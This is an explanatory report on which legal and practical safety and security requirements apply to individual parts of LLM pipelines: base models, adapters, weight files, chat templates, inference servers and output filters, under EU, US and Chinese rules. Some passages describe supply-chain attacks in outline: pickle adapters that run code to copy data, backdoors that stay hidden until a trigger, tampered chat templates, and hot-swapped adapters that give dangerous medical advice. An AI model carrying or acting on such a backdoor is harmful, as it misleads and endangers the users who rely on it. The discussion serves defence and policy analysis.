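# Safety and security requirements for the individual components of AI pipelines

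## The parts of an LLM pipeline and what a requirement on a part means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies use LLMs to run chatbots, search tools and assistants, but few build the whole product themselves. One developer trains the model, another adjusts it for a particular job, a volunteer project writes the software that runs it, and the company downloads all of this and combines it. A component, or part, is anything in an LLM application that someone can supply separately. The integrator is the person or organisation that assembles the parts into a working system and puts it into use. Engineers call the arrangement a pipeline because a user's question passes through the parts in a fixed order.

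Lawmakers have written AI rules mostly for finished products and the makers of large general models. Someone can usually publish a small file that changes a model's behaviour without showing that the file is safe. Organisations that load such files have "no requirement to track or verify these changes", according to SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*.

Many integrators could not say exactly what their product contains. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and tried to trace the components of each. Software libraries were easy to trace because programmers list them in a standard file. But only 2,008 of the applications named the models they used, and only 308 mentioned a dataset. In addition, 42.8% of the models relied on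 other models, which must also be traced. These applications were shared publicly, and companies may well keep better internal records. The usual remedy is a bill of materials (SBOM for software, AIBOM for AI systems), which lists a product's components, but an integrator can list only what its suppliers disclose.

A hypothetical small health insurer wants an assistant to answer its members' questions about cover and claims. It has two engineers and cannot afford to train a model, so they download a base model, which is a pretrained model that others build on. The model has 8 billion parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. Developers train some base models to refuse harmful requests, but the engineers have not found out whether this is one of them. To make the model sound like an insurance clerk, they add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes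 a base model's behaviour without replacing it. The adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind, and comes from a stranger's account. Both downloads include smaller files that nobody at the insurer has opened. The engineers run the model on a rented machine with an open-source inference server, the software that loads a model, receives requests and returns the model's output.

### The path of one request

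A member asks whether her plan covers physiotherapy after a knee operation. The insurer's application puts a standing instruction before her question (answer from the plan documents, send medical questions to the nurse line) and passes on a list of messages, each labelled with its speaker.

A model cannot use that list directly, because it only continues a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, each with a number. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that this is also true of models trained for conversation. So a chat template, a short program shipped with the model, turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads, with markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. The markers have to match the ones used in the model's training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the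 wrong ones make performance "drastically worse". The template may also have to add the opening of the assistant's turn, because without it a model may continue the member's question instead of answering it.

Some models come without a chat template. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, rejects every chat request to such a model until the integrator supplies a template, according to an older version of its documentation, *OpenAI Compatible Server*. A hurried engineer will probably copy one from a search result.

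Next the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and looks up their numbers. The server feeds these to the base model, and the adapter's numbers adjust some of the base model's weights. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats this until the model produces an end marker. One copy of a base model can serve several adapters, because each request names an adapter where it would otherwise name a model. The worked example in vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* combines a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta with an adapter from an individual user's account that is used for writing database queries. The single command that combines them has no step for checking the model or the adapter.

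The tokenizer turns the output back into words. These should pass through an output filter before they reach the member. The filter is a separate program, often a second, smaller model, that blocks harmful or forbidden content. The insurer's downloads didn't include one, and the first version of its assistant sends replies straight to the member.

| Part | Usual maker | Form in which it arrives | The insurer's copy |
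|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | AI company or research laboratory | Weight files of several gigabytes | 8 billion parameters, in safetensors files |
| Adapter | Anyone with a graphics processor and some training examples | Small weight file and a settings file | A stranger's LoRA adapter, in a pickle file |
| Tokenizer | The base model's developer | Small files beside the weights | From the base model's page |
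| Chat template | Whoever trained the model for conversation, or whoever repackaged it | Short program, alone or inside another file | From the adapter's page |
| Inference server | Open-source project or cloud company | Software package | Open source, on a rented machine |
| Output filter | The integrator or a specialist supplier | Separate program or second model | None yet |

People store and share a model's learned numbers in a weight file. Writing an object in a program's memory to a file is called serialization, and rebuilding the object from the file is called deserialization. Pickle is an old, general-purpose Python format, and deserializing a pickle file can run code. Safetensors holds only numbers and simple metadata. GGUF packs weights and metadata into one file for use on a local machine. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes this metadata as including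 the tokenizer's settings and the chat template.

GGUF matters here because third parties often make the files. Model developers typically release weights at full precision, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, and leave it to others to produce a version that is ready to run. At two bytes per number, the insurer's 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. Rounding each number to half a byte (quantization) reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Users seem to prefer the repackaged files. In a list of trending models on Hugging Face's *Models* page in late October 2026, the developer's own copy of a text model named flint had about 14,000 downloads, and a GGUF copy from another account had about 178,000. Download counts are a rough measure, but a gap that wide suggests most people running flint got it from someone other than its developer.

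Suppose one of the insurer's engineers does the same and tests the assistant at home on a GGUF copy. She is then testing a third person's rounding and template, neither of which members will use.

### Safety and security

A system is safe if it does no harm in use, and secure if nobody can tamper with it or break in. People who work on LLMs often use the two words loosely, but some distinguish them deliberately. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) starts from the three traditional aims of computer security (keeping data confidential, keeping data and the system's behaviour correct, and keeping the service running) and adds safety as a separate aim, which covers problems such as dangerous recommendations.

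The insurer's base model could easily be secure but unsafe. Suppose the engineers confirm that the model file is identical to the one its developer published, and they keep the server patched and behind a firewall. A member asks how much paracetamol she can take if she drinks wine every evening. The developer never trained the model to be careful with such questions, and there is no filter, so the assistant gives her a confident figure that is too high. An auditor who looked only for break-ins would pass the system, because nobody attacked it.

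Conversely, the stranger's adapter may give sensible, polite answers to all five hundred of the engineers' test questions and still be unsafe to load. It came as a pickle file, and when the server loaded it, code inside the file copied the claims database to a machine abroad. More test questions would not have revealed this, because the code didn't make the adapter's answers any worse.

Two parts that each work correctly can also cause harm without an attacker if they are incompatible. For models made up of many sub-networks, vLLM has a mode that serves adapters with two different internal layouts side by side. In that mode, the server relies on the layout the operator declares and does not check the adapter file. vLLM's developers warn that a wrong declaration will "silently produce garbage outputs", with no error at load time.

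A security failure can lead to a safety failure. If the operator has enabled the feature, vLLM can replace a loaded adapter with another of the same name while the server is running. An intruder who gained access to this feature could install an adapter that advises the insurer's members to stop taking their medicines, and the adapter's name in the insurer's records would stay the same. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so a part with a backdoor counts as compromised from the day it arrives but looks safe until someone enters the trigger.

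### What a model hub vouches for

The insurer found its parts on a model hub, a website from which people download models, adapters and datasets. Hugging Face, the largest hub, listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. Nvidia is buying it for $12.93 billion in a deal expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

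Most models on Hugging Face have very few users. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), cited Hugging Face's own summer review, which found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A popular model has many users who may notice when something is wrong, but a stranger's insurance adapter almost certainly does not.

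Hugging Face scans a repository for malware at every upload and warns visitors if the scanner marks a file as unsafe, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A file with no mark may not have been scanned yet, or the scan may have failed. For pickle files, the hub also lists the outside functions each one calls. Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, run their own scans, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes in its *Hugging Face* guide that users can see Protect AI's results before they download.

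Uploaders can also sign their files cryptographically. A signature supplies part of a component's provenance, the record of who made it, from what, and how it has changed since. It does not make the file safe, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* acknowledges. The page also describes the hub's own scan as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users to check whether something is safe.

All this concerns security, and only part of it. A virus scanner doesn't check what a model will tell a member about paracetamol. Three of the thirty models on that October trending list had "uncensored" in their names, and such models can still pass a scan. Model pages have a model card, which describes the model's uses and limits, but the uploader normally writes it.

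Models also lack an official record of known faults. Software libraries have a public register of vulnerabilities, where Ma and colleagues found 1,229 entries for the 8,862 libraries in their collection. For models, they had to search user discussions instead, and found 325 reported problems across 109,211 models. The lower rate for models probably reflects poor record-keeping rather than fewer faults.

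### Law, contract, standard and guidance

A requirement is a binding condition that a component must meet before anyone supplies or uses it. Many documents appear to contain requirements, but most of them do not bind the reader. For example, whether "scan every adapter before you load it" is a requirement depends on where the sentence appears.

In a statute, a requirement is a legal duty. It binds everyone the law covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and an authority can fine violators or order them to stop. Who is covered depends on the law's definitions. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model", its term for a model that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Whether someone who uploads a single adapter has legal duties can depend on whether they fall under such a definition.

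In an agreement between the insurer and the company that hosts its server, the same sentence is a contract term. It binds only those two parties, and if the hosting company skips the scan, the insurer can sue. Contracts can also remove protection. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) say that downloading content is "at your own risk" and that the content comes "as is", and they cap liability for a free service at $50 except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence. Uploaders promise that their content is neither misleading nor unlawful, but they make that promise to Hugging Face, so the insurer would have a hard time enforcing it.

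A published standard is a specification that a recognised body issues for voluntary use. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Standards confuse people because they use the words "requirement" and "shall". An auditor can refuse to certify a company that doesn't meet the requirements, but a company needs the certificate only if a law or a customer insists on it.

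Guidance is advice, sometimes very good advice, and is not binding by itself. For example, vLLM's developers advise against enabling runtime adapter loading in production except in an "isolated, fully trusted environment". An engineer can still enable it by changing one setting, and this breaks no law or contract unless her employer has signed a contract that forbids it.

The same words can move from one category to another. If the insurer copied vLLM's warning into its hosting agreement, the hosting company would then be contractually bound to follow it. A legislature can refer to a standard in a statute, or accept conformity with it as evidence that a company has obeyed the law. So when a supplier tells the insurer that an adapter "meets all requirements", the engineers should ask who wrote them and what would have happened if the adapter had not met them. Often, the requirements are just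 recommendations from a blog post that the supplier chose to follow. The insurer has legal duties over its members' health records whichever parts it chooses.

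## What the law requires of each part

Data-protection law covers the insurer's health records but not the engineers' choice of adapter, which falls under the laws on AI and on software. Suppose the insurer's members live in the European Union, which has more binding rules of this kind than the United States.

The EU's AI Act places duties on people who supply general-purpose AI models and on people who supply or use AI systems, which are finished applications. The insurer's base model probably falls under the rules for models, and its assistant under the rules for systems. An adapter, a chat template or an inference server is usually neither a model nor a system, so most of the Act applies to these parts only through the application that contains them.

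### The base model

It is hard to check whether a model is general-purpose, so EU regulators use a rule of thumb based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

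For the usual kind of LLM, the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. If the insurer's base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

That is about seven times the threshold. There are exceptions both above and below the threshold. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even at 10^24 operations, because it does a single job.

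The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Uploading a model to a hub can count as placing it on the market, in which case the uploader, not the hub, is the provider. The engineers should still read the licence, because if a developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and the insurer builds the model into its assistant anyway, the European Commission regards the insurer as the model's provider. Its two engineers would then have to give regulators documents about a training run they never saw.

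The *Article 53* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act lists what every provider must do. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, including how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. They must give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

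All of these are duties to describe the model or to respect copyright. A developer could test its model, find that it gives dangerous advice about painkillers, record this accurately in the documentation, and still meet its documentation duties under Article 53 if it released the model unchanged. The insurer would learn of the problem if it read the documentation.

### What open-source developers do not have to provide

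The insurer may not even get that document, because Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from the duty to provide documentation to regulators and integrators. A separate article exempts them from appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, so an integrator using a free model can find out roughly what the developer trained it on, but has no right to the developer's account of the model's limitations.

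The exemption for open models applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. It accepts terms that restrict dangerous uses, provided the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate.

The developer also must not make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support, but it may not offer the model only through its own website with a fee or paid advertisements. It also may not collect users' personal data as a condition of access, unless it uses the data only to keep the model secure.

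Finally, the weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public. This partly replaces the documentation that the exemption waives, because the Commission expects the usage information to cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it, with suitable settings where applicable. A chat template seems to belong in this information, since a conversational model works badly without the right one. But the guidelines do not discuss chat templates, and a developer could reasonably argue that the weights and a short description are enough.

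### Models with systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for the most advanced models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add other models. Training the insurer's base model took about one-fourteenth of that number. A model of its size would have to train on about 208 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

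According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers in this class must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines that hold it. Open-source developers are not exempt. A provider cannot leave the class by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission counts those as part of managing the risk.

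These are the closest the Act comes to a safety and security requirement on a single part. They would help the insurer little even if its model were large enough for them to apply, because they concern harm on the scale of the whole EU market. A wrong dose for one member is serious for her and for the insurer, but it is not a systemic risk under the Act.

The duties on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order it withdrawn from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the engineers chose an older model, its provider may not have to comply yet.

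Enforcement has so far concentrated on large companies. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews described lab incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

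An integrator can also start a case through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which accepts complaints from companies that build on someone else's model. Complainants must give their names and reasons. If the insurer's base model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the insurer could complain about a missing training summary, but not about missing documentation of the model's limits.

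### The adapter and the one-third rule

Under the AI Act, the stranger who trained the insurer's adapter could become the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

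For the insurer's base model, a third of 7.2 × 10^23 is 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Suppose the stranger trained the adapter on 10 million tokens, which is about 20,000 question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each. The same formula gives:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

The threshold is 500,000 times the adapter's estimated training compute. The estimate is slightly high, because LoRA training keeps the base model's weights fixed and so skips some of the arithmetic.

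The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so in practice the rule compares amounts of training text. The stranger would have needed 5 trillion tokens, a third of the base model's training text. Hardly anyone who publishes an adapter has that much text or could pay to train on it.

If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead sets the threshold for ordinary models at a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The compute used for the insurer's adapter is still below this threshold by a factor of about 70,000.

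The one-third figure is only indicative. The guidelines do not bind providers, each case needs its own assessment, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A lawyer could argue that an adapter which removes a model's refusals changes its capabilities significantly, however little compute it took. The European Commission's wording gives this argument some support, since "significant change" is the underlying test and compute is a proxy for it. But the argument conflicts with the Commission's stated intention, because its FAQ describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional and the guidelines state that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

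Even a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it, and to supply a copyright policy and a training summary for that data. The modifier does not have to show that the adapter is safe. If the adapter is free and open source, the documentation duties probably do not apply either.

### Parts inside a high-risk system

The AI Act's most demanding rules apply to high-risk systems, which are either intended for certain sensitive purposes or form part of products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss one of these purposes, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

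The insurer's assistant only answers questions about cover and claims, so it is probably not high-risk. But *High-risk AI in financial services*, by the law firm William Fry, explains that a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. If the engineers let the assistant estimate a member's premium from her medical history, the high-risk rules would also cover its answers about physiotherapy.

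In that case the insurer would need information from the people who made the system's parts. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the rule as amended in July 2026. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs from the supplier to comply with the Act. This does not apply to suppliers who offer parts to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the part is a general-purpose AI model.

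Applied to the insurer's parts, the rule produces some odd results:

- The base model needs a written agreement even if it is free, because it is a general-purpose model. The article doesn't explain how a developer with thousands of anonymous downloaders would make one with each of them.
- The adapter needs no agreement if the stranger published it under an open-source licence. If he forbade commercial use, or attached no licence, the exemption doesn't cover him, and the insurer would have to negotiate with someone it may know only by a username.
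- The open-source inference server is exempt. The company that rents out the machine sells a service, so it probably is not.
- An output filter bought from a specialist supplier needs an agreement.

The article requires suppliers to help but sets no standard that the part itself must meet. The exemption removes the requirement for a written agreement for the parts that are easiest to download without knowing who made them. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

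Article 15 of the Act comes closer to addressing the security of parts. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, its safeguards must address poisoned training data and tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". The engineers load their adapter but do not train with it, so the adapter may not fit that phrase, but the general duty to resist outsiders would cover a backdoor. The duty falls on the insurer, as provider of the finished system, and Article 15 requires nothing of the person who uploaded the bad part.

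These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, such as insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. Many of the technical standards and guidelines that companies would need were still unfinished. Most of the Act's transparency rules did start in August 2026, so the insurer must already make sure its members know they are talking to a machine.

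### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly to individual components than the AI Act does. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including software components that companies sell separately. A manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, reduce them to an acceptable level before sale, and test the product regularly afterwards. It must also handle newly discovered vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter.

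Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Commission published guidance on them in July 2026, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises. The guidance is the best indication of which parts of a pipeline the law will cover, though it is not binding.

A program that a customer downloads and installs is a product. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that software is not a product if it runs elsewhere and the customer only reaches it through a browser. An inference server that engineers install on their own machine can therefore be a product, while the insurer's assistant is not one as long as members use it on a website. If the insurer offers the assistant as a phone app, the app is a product. The rented machine behind it probably comes under the law too, because the app couldn't answer without it.

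The supply must also be commercial. Free and open-source software is outside the main duties if people can get it without paying. Supply becomes commercial if the publisher charges for the software, uses it to make money from other products, or requires users to hand over personal data for reasons other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A donation link or the option to buy support does not normally make a project commercial.

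A company that publishes free and paid versions of the same program has the lighter duties of an open-source "steward" for the free one. A private individual who publishes a free version has no duties under the law. An unpaid volunteer project that publishes an inference server will usually not have a manufacturer's duties, but a company that sells its own edition of the same server will have all of them.

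The law compensates for this by making the integrator responsible. A manufacturer that puts free components into a commercial product must exercise due diligence over them, and the finished product, including those components, must comply with the law. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer. The insurer would have these duties for its phone app but would have none under this law for its website, even if both were built from identical components.

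Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with the first report due within 24 hours. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on the market. A company that sells an inference server must therefore report an attack on a version it released years ago, although it does not yet have to meet the security requirements meant to prevent such attacks.

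### Whether a weight file is software

It is unclear whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers weight files. The law defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A program reads a safetensors file but does not execute it, so on an ordinary reading the file is data.

GGUF and pickle files are harder to classify, because GGUF files can contain a chat template and pickle files can run code. Taken literally, the definition could cover one copy of a model but not another with the same weights in a different format. There is also a reasonable argument for covering model files in every format, because weights determine what an application does much as code does in an ordinary program, and bad weights leave a buyer no better off than bad code would.

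Orrick reports that the Commission may issue guidance on how this law fits with the AI Act. That guidance would be a natural place to settle whether weight files count as software. Until then, a cautious company selling them should probably assume that regulators might treat them that way.

Free models face a further uncertainty, because the Act's definition of free and open-source software requires openly shared source code, and weights have no source code in the usual sense. If a company gives a model away to attract customers to its paid cloud service, the weights could count as software but not as open-source software. The stranger who made the insurer's adapter is an individual with nothing to sell, so the Act does not apply to him, however his file is classified.

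### Liability for a defective part

The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives people harmed by a defective product a right to compensation without having to show that anyone was careless. Unlike the other two laws, it does not require anyone to check a part before supplying it. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into their own laws by that date.

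Software is a product under the Directive, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The website version of the assistant is therefore a product, although the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it. Information and digital files as such are not products, so it is again unclear whether a weight file is one. That doubt matters less here because the Directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone builds into a product or connects to it. An adapter seems to meet that definition even if a weight file on its own would not be a product.

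Who is liable for a defective component depends on where the integrator got it. If the insurer bought the adapter from a company, both are liable, and an injured member can claim the full amount from either. If a stranger wrote the adapter and supplied it as free and open-source software outside a commercial activity, the Directive does not apply to that software and the stranger is not liable. The insurer is still liable because it built the adapter into a commercial product. "As is" terms on a download page do not affect the member's claim, since companies cannot limit this liability by contract.

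Whether the Directive applies also depends on the kind of harm. If a member damages her liver by following the assistant's advice on paracetamol, she can claim for personal injury. If code in the pickle file copies her claims history to a machine abroad, she would have to rely on data-protection law instead, because the harm is a breach of privacy. If the assistant wrongly tells her that her plan covers physiotherapy and she has to pay the bill, the Directive does not cover her loss because it is purely financial.

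The insurer's lawyers would probably reply to the paracetamol claim that the assistant gave the member information, and that information is not a product. They could cite *VI v KRONE* (2021), in which the Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing a wrong health tip about horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. The member could answer that her complaint is about the software that produced the advice, and that the Directive's preamble treats AI systems as software that can cause damage when it runs. Her argument seems stronger because the assistant, unlike a newspaper, is software that runs, but courts have not had a chance to apply the new rules.

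Proving the case should be easier than before. The member still has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court can order the insurer to disclose its evidence, and will presume a defect if it doesn't. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the model works. For this reason, Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to map and document their whole supply chain, and an insurer that can't say where its adapter came from would have a weak defence.

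The insurer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so it is no defence that the two engineers never opened the file. A third party's attack does not reduce the insurer's liability if a vulnerability in the product made the attack possible.

An assistant that went into service in November 2026 is under the old rules at first, but a substantial modification after 9 December can bring it under the new ones. Replacing the adapter might count as a substantial modification if the new adapter creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk.

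### The United States

US federal policy has concentrated on a few very capable models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Export controls are legally binding, so for those weeks the government had imposed a legal condition on a component. But it acted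 case by case, and integrators have no published test to consult for what a model must pass.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major bills before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. None of the bills is law. They concern frontier models, so they would almost certainly not cover the insurer's 8-billion-parameter model or its adapter.

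The government can also set requirements as a customer. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, told them in memorandum M-22-18 to have software suppliers sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. Agencies did not need a statement for open-source software they downloaded themselves. The office withdrew the rule in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, so there is no longer a uniform federal requirement. An agency may still ask for the statement or for a bill of materials, and the supplier has to comply if the contract requires either.

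### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, come closer to setting a requirement for a component. They require providers of services offered to the public to use foundation models "from lawful sources". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities.

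China's cybersecurity standards committee set a more specific rule in TC260-003, a technical document it issued in 2024 to support those assessments. A provider that builds on someone else's foundation model must use one that has been filed with the authorities. TC260-003 is not a statute. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is classed as recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates.

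Official practice still gives integrators a reason to choose a filed model, because an application that directly calls one can go through a simpler registration with the local internet regulator. A Chinese insurer would therefore have a strong incentive to check its base model's status, and might find it hard to launch a public service without doing so. This does not mean that the law requires every service to use a filed model. The rule concerns the base model and does not set up a similar filing for each adapter, template or inference server.

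### Duties by part

The table shows EU law as of 5 December 2026. "Liability" means liability under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026.

| Part | Binding duties in force now | Adopted but not yet applicable | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Copyright policy and training summary; documentation unless open source; testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for systemic-risk models | Written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system; liability if supplied commercially | Any duty to make an ordinary model refuse harmful requests |
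| Adapter | None, unless the modifier counts as a provider under the one-third rule | Written agreement if used in a high-risk system and not open source; liability if supplied commercially | Testing or documentation of a typical adapter before upload |
| Weight file | None specific to the format; unclear whether cyber reporting applies | Unclear whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies | A ban on formats that can run code |
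| Tokenizer and chat template | None specific to them; cyber reporting may apply if sold as software | Cyber Resilience Act duties if sold as software; liability if supplied commercially | A check that the template matches the model |
| Inference server | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, if a commercial product | Full Cyber Resilience Act duties from 11 December 2027, if a commercial product; liability | A duty to supply the server with an output filter |
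| Output filter | The same reporting duty, if a commercial product that the customer installs | The same duties as for the server; written agreement if used in a high-risk system and not open source | A general duty to have a filter |
| Finished assistant | Transparency towards users | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027, if it prices insurance; Cyber Resilience Act duties if offered as an app; liability | A general duty to verify every part before launch |

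## Why so few requirements apply to single parts

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The EU sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and the same adapter or server program can end up in a spam filter, a school or a hospital. Whether a part does harm depends largely on where it is used, so a rule about the part alone could miss the danger and burden harmless uses. This is the main argument against requirements on parts, and it is a good one, but it covers fewer properties than people sometimes assume. Practical causes such as licences and money explain many of the other gaps.

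### The argument that safety belongs to the whole system

In March 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* that a model can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. An LLM can write such emails very well. But the text is ordinary, such as a request to read an attached file before a deadline, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To build a model that never helps with phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

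They find the same pattern in disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could accurately summarise news stories, and a propagandist could then add misleading context. So they want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, like existing email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

Safety engineers reached a similar view in a different way. Nancy Leveson, whose field of systems safety studies accidents in complex technology, treats safety as an emergent property, which comes from how the parts interact and which nobody can find by examining them one at a time. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this work to AI and stress that an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

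The insurer could easily have an accident like that. Suppose it buys an output filter that deletes phone numbers, so that the assistant can't leak members' contact details. The model, following its standing instruction, tells a member with chest pain to ring the nurse line and gives the number. Both parts have passed their tests, but the filter deletes the number and the member receives the advice without it.

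A part's good record elsewhere is also weak evidence. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing told regulators a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The MAX version differed in important ways, which nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. An adapter that worked well for another insurer might have relied on a filter or an instruction that this insurer doesn't have.

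Schnurr (2026) bases policy advice on this argument in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). The paper is about the AI Act's rule that suppliers must help the providers of high-risk systems. He warns against turning high-risk duties into general duties for everyone who supplies a part. For instance, an AI agent may call a web search service, and the search company has no way of knowing that the agent is sorting job applications. A supplier with many customers could also face a flood of requests for information. Some suppliers might stay out of medicine and other high-risk fields, where AI could do a lot of good.

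Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave his series support or input, and all three could benefit from lighter duties on suppliers. Still, he calls information sharing vital, and he suggests that the more a part affects the system's risks, the more a provider should be able to ask about it. The insurer's adapter affects every answer, so the insurer could ask a great deal about it. But the insurer has no contract with the stranger who made the adapter, so under Schnurr's proposal the stranger would have no duty to the insurer.

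These arguments are consistent with testing individual parts. Kroll and colleagues call good test results on a model necessary, and object only to treating them as proof that the system is safe. Leveson's point refutes the claim that good parts are enough to make a system safe, but it doesn't show that bad parts are harmless.

### Which properties depend on use

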